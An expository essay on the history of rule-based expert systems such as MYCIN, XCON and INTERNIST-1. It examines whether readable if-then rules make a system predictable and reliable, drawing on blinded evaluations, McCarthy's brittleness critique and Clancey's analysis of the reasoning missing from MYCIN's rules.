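# What the failures of expert systems show about readable AI

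## Rule-based expert systems and what was claimed for them

An expert system is a program that applies knowledge taken from human specialists to a narrow task, such as choosing an antibiotic or checking that a computer order includes all the necessary parts. Most expert systems store that knowledge as if-then rules, which a person can read. A system's domain is the range of cases its builders meant it to handle. Stanford researchers began work in this direction in the mid-1960s with DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data. By 1980, a large computer manufacturer was using a rule-based program in its daily business.

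Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, who led much of the work on the medical program MYCIN, included readability in their definition of an expert system. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of their 1984 book on the project, defines an expert system as a program that provides expert-level solutions to complex problems, that people can understand, and that is flexible enough to take in new knowledge easily. By this definition, a program that matched the best specialists but that nobody could understand would not be an expert system. The definition describes what the builders were aiming for, which any given program may or may not have achieved.

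### How rules produce an answer

The rule base is the system's full set of if-then rules (the Stanford group used the broader term "knowledge base"). Working memory holds the facts of the current case, both those the user has typed in and those the program has concluded so far. The inference engine decides which rules to apply and in what order. Because the engine contains no medical or chemical knowledge, builders can reuse it with a new rule base for another subject. The MYCIN group did this with EMYCIN, a version of its program that it used to build systems in several areas of medicine and engineering.

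Under MYCIN's Rule 009, as given in *Methods for Generating Explanations* by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, if an organism's gram stain is negative (the gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups) and its shape is a coccus, or sphere, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 showing how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion. When several rules bore on the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their certainty factors by a formula. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) explains that each rule was executable code in the language LISP, in so fixed a format that the program could translate it into English automatically. Doctors therefore read a translation of the code that ran, whereas an ordinary manual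 can stop matching the program it describes.

An engine can use Rule 009 in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from the facts. Suppose working memory holds "gram-negative" and "coccus". The engine compares these facts with the conditions of the rules, finds that Rule 009 fits, and adds "*Neisseria*, 0.8" to working memory. If another rule has *Neisseria* among its conditions, that rule may now apply too. The engine continues until nothing more follows.

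In backward chaining the engine starts from a question. To identify an organism, it searches for rules that conclude something about identity, finds Rule 009, and turns the rule's conditions into new questions about the organism's gram stain and shape. Where no rule can supply an answer, the program asks the user. These chains can run several rules deep. In an example from Scott and colleagues, a rule about identity required the organism's category. Another rule could supply the category for a gram-negative rod that grows with or without oxygen, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, so the program asked the doctor whether the infection was caught there. Forward and backward chaining are logically equivalent when run to the end on the same facts, but they differ in the order of work and in which questions the user sees.

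Several rules may fit working memory at the same moment, and conflict resolution is the procedure by which the engine picks one of them. The simplest procedure is a fixed order, which Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, illustrate with a toy system of two rules:

- Rule 1: if memory contains DD and an expression beginning with EE, add BB.
- Rule 2: if memory contains XX, add CC and DD.

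At the start, memory contains XX and an expression beginning with EE, but no DD. The engine tries Rule 1, which does not fit, and then Rule 2, which fits and adds CC and DD. On the next cycle Rule 1 fits and adds BB. The engine checks the rules against the whole of memory at every cycle, so any change in memory can alter what happens next. MYCIN mostly did not need to choose between rules, because its engine tried every rule relevant to a question and combined the evidence.

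### MYCIN and XCON

MYCIN grew out of a collaboration that began at Stanford in about 1972 between computer scientists, including Buchanan, and specialists in drugs and infectious disease. Shortliffe, then a medical student, wrote the first version. The program advised doctors on treating bacterial infections, at first only those of the blood. It was meant to help with choosing a drug before the bacteria had been identified, as doctors often must. A blood sample may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but positive identification takes 24 to 48 hours or longer. Davis and colleagues also cite an estimate that one American in four received penicillin in a single year and that almost 90% of those prescriptions were unnecessary. In 1975 the program had some 200 rules and worked by backward chaining. In one sample consultation, about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood, it put 48 questions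 to the doctor, listed six possible organisms, and recommended two drugs, with doses, that would cover all six. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* also describes two companion programs, one that explained and justified what the advice program had done and one that let experts update the knowledge base. MYCIN remained a research program. The group had planned to test it on hospital wards but never did.

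John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to configure computers. DEC sold its VAX-11/780 as a large set of parts, about 90 in a typical order, with many constraints on how they could fit together. The program took a customer's order, added any missing parts, and drew diagrams for the technician who assembled the machine. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) calls the program R1 and notes that it had been called XCON during its first few months. It became generally known as XCON. The program worked by forward chaining, and in June 1980 it had 772 rules, of which 480 dealt with configuration itself. In paraphrase, one rule is that if the current task is assigning devices, a disk drive with two ports has no controller yet, and two controllers of the right type are free, the program attaches the drive to both.

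McDermott's work on XCON suggests that readable rules help people find and fix a program's errors. He spent five or six days learning the task from DEC's staff, read two manuals, and wrote fewer than 200 rules about the domain, which handled simple orders but made many mistakes on harder ones. For the next four months experts pointed out errors in the program's output. For each error McDermott found the rule responsible, asked the expert what was wrong with its conditions, and changed the rule or split it in two. In a formal check late in 1979, six experts spent one to two hours on each of 50 orders the program had configured and found 12 faulty pieces of knowledge. After McDermott corrected these, the orders that had exposed them were resubmitted, and the program got them all right. This shows that the repairs worked, but it is weak evidence of how the program would do on new orders. Its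 later use provides some evidence of that. Between January and June 1980 XCON configured over 500 orders, and McDermott judged the results consistently adequate, though he was judging his own program.

### What the builders expected of readable rules

The MYCIN group wanted to avoid building what Davis and colleagues called a "black box". They intended each rule's conditions to include all the context it needed, so that the rule formed "by itself, a comprehensible statement of some piece of domain knowledge". *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, gives the broader aim that people should be able to use, understand or modify each rule independently of the others. If the rules met this aim, the program's advice would be easy to explain. Scott and colleagues reasoned that where a rule adequately shows why the program took an action, the program can explain the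 action simply by printing the rule.

The group had practical reasons for this. It had first tried to store medical knowledge as a network of linked concepts and found that hard to do. Asking the doctors to state everything they knew proved useless, but discussing difficult patients with them brought out individual facts, which the programmers wrote down as rules. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that the experts could then "examine and critique the rules without difficulty", and calls this quality "transparency of the knowledge base". This is evidence that the rules were readable, but it comes from favourable readers, since the doctors who criticised the rules had also supplied them.

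Expert systems were also meant to be readable so that users would trust them. Shortliffe and his colleagues listed seven requirements for a program that doctors would accept, and one was that it should explain its advice well enough for the doctor to decide whether to follow it. They assumed that doctors would want to question a program as they question a human consultant, and would not consult one they could not examine. On this view, doctors judge the program's reasoning for themselves instead of assuming it is reliable, so they have a good chance of catching an error.

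William Clancey, who worked with the Stanford group, carried the expectation furthest. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) recalls that MYCIN had performed well in formal evaluations and its explanations were supposed to teach, so in theory its rules "would be understandable and useful to students" outside the program for which experts had written them. He built a tutoring program called GUIDON on that basis. He also describes the usual medical programs of the time, which made rules attractive by contrast. They calculated probabilities without trying to capture an expert's steps of reasoning, and their users found them hard to understand.

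In a 1985 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Frederick Hayes-Roth made the case for rule-based systems in general. He was a computer scientist at Teknowledge, a company that sold expert-system technology. He wrote that these systems capture practical human knowledge in if-then rules, and that their skill grows in proportion to the size of their knowledge bases. According to him, they solve complex problems by selecting the relevant rules and combining the results, and they work out the best order of rules as they go. He also wrote that they explain their conclusions by retracing their reasoning and translating each rule they used into ordinary language. The claim about growth can be true only if a new rule seldom interferes with the existing ones.

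Most expert systems are no longer in use, but the argument for them is still common. People who prefer symbolic AI (programs that work on explicit rules and logic), or hybrids of rules and neural networks, often defend their preference by saying that people can inspect the rules and therefore trust the result.

### Three claims in one

That "therefore" covers a good deal of ground. Spelled out, the assumption is a chain of three claims:

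- The system is readable: a person can read and understand its parts one by one.
- A readable system is predictable: someone who has read it can work out in advance what it will do.
- A predictable system is reliable: it gives acceptable results, including on cases its builders did not foresee.

Being able to read each rule in a system does not guarantee being able to predict what the whole system will do. Davis and King's toy system has two plain rules. Rule 1 does not mention XX, yet the engine applied it only because XX was in memory and triggered Rule 2. An effect like this, which arises from several rules together and is stated in none of them, is a rule interaction. It is easy to trace with two rules, but XCON had 772. McDermott counted that an average of three different rules could directly follow any given rule, and that configuring one order took an average of 1,056 rule applications.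 Someone who understood every rule perfectly would still have to follow about a thousand steps to know what the program would do with a single order.

The builders' answer was to design the rules so that a reader would not need to trace the whole system. MYCIN's engine tried all the relevant rules regardless of order, so the experts who wrote them did not have to think about sequence. For all but one part of XCON's task, the rules' conditions were strict enough that any step they allowed would lie on the way to a solution if there was one. When such a design succeeds, checking each rule separately comes close to checking the system. Whether it succeeds depends on the particular rules and on whether the design still holds after people have added several hundred more, so no one can settle it from the meaning of "readable".

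A different gap separates predictable programs from reliable ones, because a program can predictably give wrong answers. An expert who foresees a bad result can correct the rule behind it, much as DEC's experts did once they saw XCON's mistakes. But somebody has to think of the case beforehand and know enough to recognise the result as bad, which is least likely in cases the builders did not foresee. If-then rules are much older than computers. Buchanan and Shortliffe mention Babylonian tablets, catalogued by about 650 BC, that hold many such rules for everyday life and medicine. According to one, a man who accidentally treads on a lizard and kills it will prevail over his adversary. Anyone who reads that rule can tell what it predicts, but it is no guide to who will win.

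## Blinded tests of medical programs, and cases outside their domain

The lizard rule can be rejected without a trial, but MYCIN's rules are harder to judge because specialists in infectious disease often disagree about the best treatment for the same patient. An early evaluation of the program's advice on blood infections ran into this disagreement. It was also unblinded, so possible bias made its encouraging results hard to interpret. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) set out to remove the bias in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. Several of them had helped build the program, so they left the judging to specialists elsewhere.

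### MYCIN and the Stanford specialists

The new test concerned meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. As usual, the prescribers had to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules on meningitis chose ten patients, all difficult to diagnose, from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The ten had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal and one bacterial case, and between one and three viral cases. The researchers wrote a summary of each patient's history, examination, laboratory results and hospital stay up to the start of treatment. They then ran MYCIN, unmodified, on these summaries.

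Eight people at Stanford with no connection to the project wrote prescriptions from the same summaries. Five were faculty specialists in infectious disease, and the others were a research fellow in the field, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student. They could consult any reference book and take as long as they liked. MYCIN's advice and the treatment the hospital had given brought the total to ten prescriptions for each patient.

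Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on treating meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The researchers put these in random order and a standard format, and did not tell the specialists that one prescriber was a computer program. For each patient, the specialists wrote down their own treatment, then marked each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Yu and colleagues counted the first two ratings as acceptance.

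| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Patients for whom most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Patients whose treatable infection the drugs did not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
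| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came top, but the best faculty specialist was only two ratings behind, so it seems fairest to call the result a tie with good specialists. Yu and colleagues' statistical test shows only that ratings differed among the ten prescribers, not that MYCIN beat the faculty. A tie was still impressive, since three of the Stanford faculty had the publications to qualify as evaluators themselves.

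Every prescriber's scores were low, partly because of bad prescriptions and partly because the evaluators disagreed with one another. In six of the ten cases the smear of spinal fluid had shown no organisms, so the choice of drug rested on clinical judgement. MYCIN failed to win a majority of the evaluators in three cases. It had recommended penicillin in each, and the evaluators who objected mostly wanted a combination of two drugs. But its drugs would have worked against the organism each patient turned out to have. The county hospital's doctors also covered every treatable infection, but they did it by giving two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

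This is good evidence that a program made of readable rules can be reliable inside its domain. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the main limitation, and add that testing on several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence. But a larger sample of the same kind would not test the program on cases outside its domain. Every patient in the test had infectious meningitis, and the physician who picked the cases knew it. The test included no patient whose stiff neck came from bleeding around the brain, or whose most urgent problem was something other than the infection.

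Yu and colleagues say the program succeeded partly because it never "forgets" a rare disease once someone has added information about it. However, it cannot consider a disease that nobody has added.

### INTERNIST-1 and the diseases left out

The builders of INTERNIST-1, at the University of Pittsburgh, tried to cover the whole of internal medicine. They wrote a profile of each disease instead of if-then rules, and a doctor could read each profile as a list of findings. Each finding had a number from 0 to 5 for how strongly it suggested the disease, and another from 1 to 5 for how often patients with the disease had it. After 15 person-years of work, the knowledge base held over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings.

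The program gave each candidate disease points for the findings it would explain. It subtracted points for expected findings that the patient lacked, and for findings that the disease left unexplained. It then compared the top-scoring disease with others that could account for the same findings, and chose it as the diagnosis if it was at least 90 points ahead.

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on difficult cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In these case conferences, a doctor called the discussant reasons through a patient's findings before the pathologist reveals the diagnosis. The program received only the findings available to the discussant. The pathologist's diagnosis gave the test something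 close to a right answer, which the meningitis test lacked.

The 19 test cases contained 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 correctly identified 25, 17 as definite conclusions and 8 as the top item on an unresolved list. The hospital's clinicians identified 28 and the discussants 35. The program gave 5 wrong diagnoses as definite, compared with 8 for the clinicians and 11 for the discussants. Miller and colleagues thought the program had done remarkably well given its simple methods, but judged it not reliable enough for clinical use.

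The program's most frequent error, made six times, was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it attributed a patient's low blood potassium to hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver failure. Low potassium helps to bring on that condition but does not result from it, so a doctor would have looked for a separate cause. The program's disease profiles mixed predisposing factors and effects in one list. Someone who checked the disease's list line by line would have found low potassium correctly associated with it, and would have seen the mistake only by working out how the program used the association.

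The way Miller and colleagues chose their cases shows the limits of INTERNIST-1's domain more clearly than the scores do. They began with 42 cases and rejected every one in which any major diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base, which left 19. They reasoned that such a case would not be a fair test, because the program cannot reach a diagnosis it does not contain. That is sensible for testing the program's reasoning. But for a doctor deciding whether to use the program, the 23 rejected cases matter at least as much, because INTERNIST-1 was certain to miss at least one major diagnosis in each.

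Miller and colleagues were not surprised to lose so many cases. They estimated that the knowledge base included 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If an average case has three major diagnoses, the chance that the knowledge base includes all three is about 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. So a program can cover three quarters of the diseases and still lack a major diagnosis for more than half of the patients, at least among patients as ill as these. The missing diseases were no rarer or more complex than the ones included, so a doctor could not have guessed from the difficulty of a case whether the program covered it.

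Nobody tested what INTERNIST-1 would have done with the rejected cases. It might have left the findings unresolved, because when it ran out of questions without a clear leader, it listed the remaining candidates and reported that it could not decide. But the candidates were always diseases in its knowledge base, and Miller and colleagues point out that only a disease's lead over its competitors mattered, not its absolute score. The program could therefore choose a disease that fitted the patient badly if the others fitted worse.

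Another weakness of the test was that project members read the final diagnoses before anyone entered the cases. Someone has to translate each patient's story into the program's fixed vocabulary, and a person who knows the diagnosis may choose more helpful terms than a doctor who doesn't.

### Four commercial programs

By the 1990s several diagnostic programs were on sale. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994), also in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients. The researchers entered the data using the vocabulary that each program's developer supplied, and each program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

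The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across the four programs, and none came first on every measure. On average, only 19 to 37% of the diagnoses they suggested were relevant, and they suggested fewer than half of those the experts had listed as reasonable. But each program also suggested an average of about two diagnoses per case that the experts considered relevant but had not thought of.

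A program received credit if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on its list. According to *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a later article on why such programs disappoint, the rate drops to roughly 0.35 to 0.45 when only the top five or ten suggestions count. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a meta-analysis from 2016, pools the studies of each program and reports rates of 0.68 for Dxplain, 0.62 for Iliad, 0.81 for Meditel and 0.64 for QMR. For all but Meditel, results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. A program's score seems to depend heavily on which cases the researchers give it.

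Berner and colleagues had clinicians write the cases, which made the test closer to ordinary use than one with cases screened against a single program's knowledge base. But their overall figures don't distinguish diagnoses missed because the disease was not in the knowledge base from those missed for other reasons. They concluded that the programs suit physicians who can use the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest, but a physician must already know roughly what a good answer looks like to do that.

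### The cholera case

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist, had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he describes expert systems as "brittle", meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. For example, if a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy presumes that the drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over. He explains in *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, that the damaged intestines go on losing fluid while the antibiotic works, and that this loss is likely to be fatal.

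The failure occurs because MYCIN's engine can choose only among the conclusions that its rules list. McCarthy notes that the rules deal with bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. No rule concludes that the patient needs fluids, or that the case is outside the program's competence.

The doctor cannot easily fill the gap during a consultation. If no rule mentions dehydration, the program never asks about it, and the doctor, who replies in single words or standard phrases, has no way to volunteer it. Certainty factors do not help either, because they apply only to listed conclusions, and in this case the organism is not in doubt.

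MYCIN does have one crude way of rejecting unfamiliar input. If the user names a bacterium that is not in its vocabulary, it displays "unrecognized response". The cholera bacterium was evidently in the vocabulary, so MYCIN processed the case as an ordinary one.

Suppose a doctor had checked MYCIN's rules for errors. McCarthy does not print the rules involved, but together they must amount to something like "if the organism is the cholera bacterium, tetracycline is a suitable drug", which the doctor would rightly approve. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about what treatment does to a patient, but MYCIN stored only the treatments they chose and does not predict how a patient will fare. The fault is a missing statement, which nobody would find by checking the others one at a time. To notice it, the doctor would have to think of a cholera patient and ask what else that patient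 needs. Readable rules would then help, because the doctor could work out from them what MYCIN would recommend and see that it was not enough. But the idea of trying cholera has to come from the doctor's knowledge of medicine.

MYCIN's builders could have handled this case by adding a rule that warns about fluids in cholera, or one that makes the program decline any infection outside the blood and the meninges (the membranes that meningitis affects). The second rule would also cover many cases that nobody had thought of individually, but not a patient with an ordinary blood infection who is also in danger from something the rules never mention.

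McCarthy expects that a physician given the cholera advice would know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it, so he does not claim that the advice would kill anyone. He also says that MYCIN does reasonably well without common sense, provided that the user has some and understands the program's limitations. In the discussion printed with the lecture's last part, *Common Sense Reasoning*, a questioner argued that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that whether MYCIN needed it too was "not clear".

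How much the cholera case matters therefore depends on how doctors would use the program, which the evaluations did not examine. Yu and colleagues had specialists rate finished prescriptions, but did not observe a doctor under pressure reading MYCIN's advice and deciding what else to do.

MYCIN never left the research setting, so no one found out later either. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote that routine use would require further evaluation of its reliability and effectiveness. Eight years later, McCarthy asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with microcomputers. Some thought so, if there were a way to keep the knowledge up to date. Medicine had come to understand Legionnaires' disease, for example, only after the MYCIN group finished the program. Others said it was not even close to usable except experimentally, because it could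 not detect its own limitations. McCarthy was not wholly convinced, and suspected that programmers always come to think of their users as idiots. Some experts thus gave brittleness as a reason to keep MYCIN out of practice, and there is no record of it harming a patient.

### How sharply performance falls

The common belief that expert systems work well within their domain and fail abruptly outside it has less direct support in the sources people might cite for it than one would expect.

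Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give reasons to expect trouble with cases at the limits of a system's knowledge. They call MYCIN "shallow" because most of its chains of reasoning are short and it has no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them. When no rule covers a case, the program has no underlying theory from which to work out an answer. They also observe that such systems often leave the limits of their knowledge unstated, even though the knowledge itself is explicit. Doctors refer a patient to another specialist when a problem goes beyond their expertise. Bobrow and colleagues want knowledge engineers (the people who turn experts' knowledge into rules) to define the conditions under which a system's knowledge stops applying. That is good advice, but it works only for limits that the engineer and the expert can foresee.

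Bobrow and colleagues also describe Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the paper paths in copiers. Its builders assumed that some design knowledge would always be missing. When a design broke a constraint and the program's stored advice did not lead to an acceptable change, it asked the engineer for guidance. This seems a sensible way to handle gaps, though it depends on the program having a constraint that detects the problem. Bobrow and colleagues do not measure how performance changes near the edge of a domain or claim that it falls suddenly.

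Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, draw a curve of a program's performance on a task rising with the amount of knowledge it contains, past a threshold of competence and then one of total expertise, after which more knowledge brings little benefit. They argue that many useful tasks are narrow enough for a program to become competent with between 50 and 1,000 if-then rules. If they are right, a competent expert system may contain almost nothing beyond its own task, and we would expect it to do badly as soon as it left that task. This is an inference, because the curve describes what happens as builders add knowledge for one task, not what happens as cases move away from it. The curve is also a sketch rather than a plot of results.

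In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) describe a major limitation of large software as its brittleness on problems its builders did not foresee, and cite expert systems as a recent example. They propose a very large store of common-sense knowledge as the remedy.

To measure brittleness, researchers would have to give a program cases at increasing distances from its domain, have blinded judges score the answers, and record whether the program gave any warning. None of the evaluations of MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 or the four commercial programs had that design. The count by Miller and colleagues, with 23 of 42 cases rejected, measures how often patients fell partly outside a program's knowledge, but not how badly the program would have done with them.

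The evidence is therefore uneven. We know from how MYCIN worked, without needing a trial, that it could not recognise a case outside its competence. The claim that expert systems fail badly in such cases rests mainly on examples like McCarthy's, which he reports in a few sentences without a transcript. The claim that performance drops suddenly has the least support, and INTERNIST-1 suggests that whether the drop looks sudden may depend on whether one counts diseases or patients. The program could not diagnose a disease missing from its knowledge base. But a patient with three diseases, two of them in the knowledge base, might still have received two correct diagnoses, with nothing to show the doctor that a third was missing.

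## What a close reading of MYCIN's rules found missing

William Clancey found gaps in MYCIN's rules when he tried to teach from them. These gaps were harder to see than a missing disease, which a reader can check for. His tutoring program, GUIDON, used the rules as material for teaching medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, Clancey recalls that the team thought of itself as "applications engineers". MYCIN could already answer questions about its reasoning, so they expected only to connect its answers to a tutorial.

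MYCIN's explanations were surprisingly little help to students. GUIDON, a tutoring program built on MYCIN's rules, could show a student a rule, but it could not justify the rule or explain why a doctor would use it at that point in a diagnosis. To find out why, Clancey studied the rules and questioned the doctors who had written them. He based his conclusions on that work, not on measurements of what students learned.

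### What WHY and HOW did

A doctor could respond to any of MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. The program then printed its current goal and the rule that needed it, separating the conditions it had already established from those still open. It recorded the consultation as a tree of goals, linked by the rules that had raised them, and a second WHY moved one step up this tree. HOW moved down it, from a conclusion to the grounds for it. In an example from Scott and colleagues, the doctor asks how MYCIN established that an organism can grow with or without oxygen, and the program cites Rule 027. When the doctor asks the same about the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

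Clancey prints a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times and gets three rules:

- If the patient is not a compromised host, the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed (Rule 343).
- If the patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has definitely not received corticosteroids (Rule 395).
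- If the patient is receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence that one of three bacteria is causing the meningitis (Rule 543).

This accurately explains why the program asked for the information. It leaves out that steroids weaken the immune system, and that MYCIN was therefore ruling out a cause because its effect was absent. It also leaves out why steroids should point to those three bacteria.

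When a user typed WHY, MYCIN looked up which rule contained the current goal and what that rule would conclude. A student who types WHY may instead want to know why the rule is true, or why the program is asking about steroids now and not something else. Randall Davis, who developed the WHY facility, had already pointed out that the program lacked the knowledge to answer in any other sense than the first.

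Other rules had the same gap. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes the rule for treating *Pseudomonas* in the blood, which recommends carbenicillin with a second antibiotic. Doctors combine the two because they reinforce each other, but the rule leaves this out. An expert could supply the reason, but a novice would see only that MYCIN recommended two drugs instead of one.

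### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay about it in April 1975, three months after joining the project. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. Tetracycline forms deposits in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. People consider this undesirable, so doctors avoid causing it. MYCIN stored only the first and last steps of this argument, the child's age and the ban on the drug.

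MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children is enough to exclude the drug for a six-year-old, and anyone who has read the rule can predict that result. In an unusual case, though, a doctor also needs to know the reason for the rule, and the rule alone doesn't show whether it protects the child's appearance or the child's life. The reason is that tetracycline can stain children's teeth. Clancey points out that stained teeth won't kill a young patient but the infection might, so a doctor who knows the reason may decide to break the rule.

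The age limit raises a similar problem. Clancey gives it as 8 in 1983 and 7 in 1993. A reader who has only the rule cannot judge whether the difference matters, because without the reason for the limit they wouldn't know to ask at what age the drug stops damaging the teeth.

The experts were not careless to leave out the steps between tetracycline and stained teeth. Those steps are the same for every child, so a doctor does not need to go through them each time. Clancey also found that doctors often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, and knowledge engineers met the same difficulty in other fields.

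It is also not obvious how much of the reason a builder should add. An explanation of how the drug binds to bone would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied once they learn that the drug blackens teeth, because they already know why that is bad. How much a rule must contain to be understandable therefore depends on what its reader already knows.

### Support, structure and strategy

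Clancey used Rule 543 to work out what kinds of knowledge were missing. The rule has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (0.1).

Clancey uses "support" to mean the argument for why a rule is true. The support for the steroid rule is that steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body without causing harm.

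Structure is the set of categories that connect the rule's terms with the rest of medicine. Steroid treatment is one of several conditions that make a patient a compromised host. The three bacteria are all gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. MYCIN's rules could not express relations like these, and Clancey notes that the knowledge base did not state anywhere that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

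Strategy is the plan for what to consider and when. A doctor who has established that the meningitis is bacterial asks about steroids to find out whether to consider unusual causes as well as common ones. The same plan would apply to many other diseases, but a reader of Rule 543 has to infer it from the order of the rule's conditions.

Clancey reports that the certainty factors in rules based on cause and effect generally mixed probability with a judgement of costs and benefits, including how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment. Someone who reads 0.4 beside *E. coli* in such a rule cannot tell how much of the number reflects the chance of finding that organism and how much reflects the danger of ignoring it.

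### What the order of conditions and rules did

Rule 535 has the same first three conditions as Rule 543. The fourth is that the patient is over 17, and the fifth is that the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

MYCIN's developers included the age condition to keep the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but a reader would probably take it as a medical finding that alcoholism makes only adults prone to these infections. MYCIN checked conditions in the order in which they were written, so with a child it stopped at the age condition, which came fourth, and did not ask about alcoholism. Swapping the last two conditions would leave the rule's logic and conclusions the same, but the program would then ask whether a five-year-old was an alcoholic.

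So the rule relies on an unstated assumption that young people are not alcoholics. Clancey remarks that this is not true by definition and that a certainty factor should perhaps qualify it. As written, the rule cannot apply to a 16-year-old who drinks heavily.

The first three conditions make the program establish that the patient has meningitis, and then that it is bacterial, before it looks for particular organisms. Only the fifth condition is the rule's key evidence. When Clancey set aside the conditions that controlled the order of work or screened out pointless questions, he found that the vast majority of the rules had a single condition left.

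In the other rules, the remaining conditions were related in several ways. One rule counts a certain rash as evidence for *Neisseria* if the patient does not have leukaemia, because leukaemia could explain the rash instead. The leukaemia condition looks just like the age condition in Rule 535, so a reader needs medical knowledge to see that the first rules out another explanation and the second keeps the program from asking an unnecessary question.

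The order of the rules had no medical meaning. For each goal, MYCIN tried the relevant rules in the order people had entered them, which Clancey calls "fixed, but completely arbitrary". In one consultation the program asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection caught in hospital, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen, and burns. This sequence followed no plan that could teach a student how a specialist thinks. Because MYCIN tried all the relevant rules, their order mainly affected the questions, although in other rule-based systems it can change the result.

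The experts could ignore the order of the rules, as MYCIN's builders had hoped. But the order of the conditions within each rule mattered a great deal, and the rule writers kept no record of why they had chosen it.

### How far one reading goes

Clancey's central finding is secure, because a careful reader can check whether a rule base contains a particular statement. The finding is also unlikely to be limited to MYCIN. Clancey examined several other knowledge-based programs and found none that represented the causal models, statistics or facts about the world that justified its knowledge.

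Clancey's method could not show how often the missing reasons caused anyone to make a mistake. MYCIN gave good advice in the blinded meningitis test without them. Clancey acknowledges this, and he credits the simple, uniform rules with making the program quick to build and test. The rules also made his study possible, because he could examine the medical knowledge in MYCIN and see what it lacked.

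To reorganise the rules, Clancey spent many hours consulting their original authors, help that an ordinary reader would not have. He also had to draw diagrams to recover the program's overall plan. He reports that people other than the authors found the rules difficult to modify. His most persuasive example is Rule 500, a table that assigns certainty factors to four kinds of meningitis for five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid. An expert summed up much of it in one sentence, saying that a low value suggests a virus and a high one suggests bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. A physician who had only the table could read every entry without knowing which were safe to change. The argument is reasonable, but Clancey did not test it by asking physicians to revise the table.

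### Misleading names

Some of MYCIN's terms changed meaning as the rule base grew. According to Clancey, "significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a laboratory culture. The program still worked correctly because it needed only a link between the data and the next conclusion, whatever the link was called. But a person who took the word in its ordinary sense would misunderstand the rules that used it.

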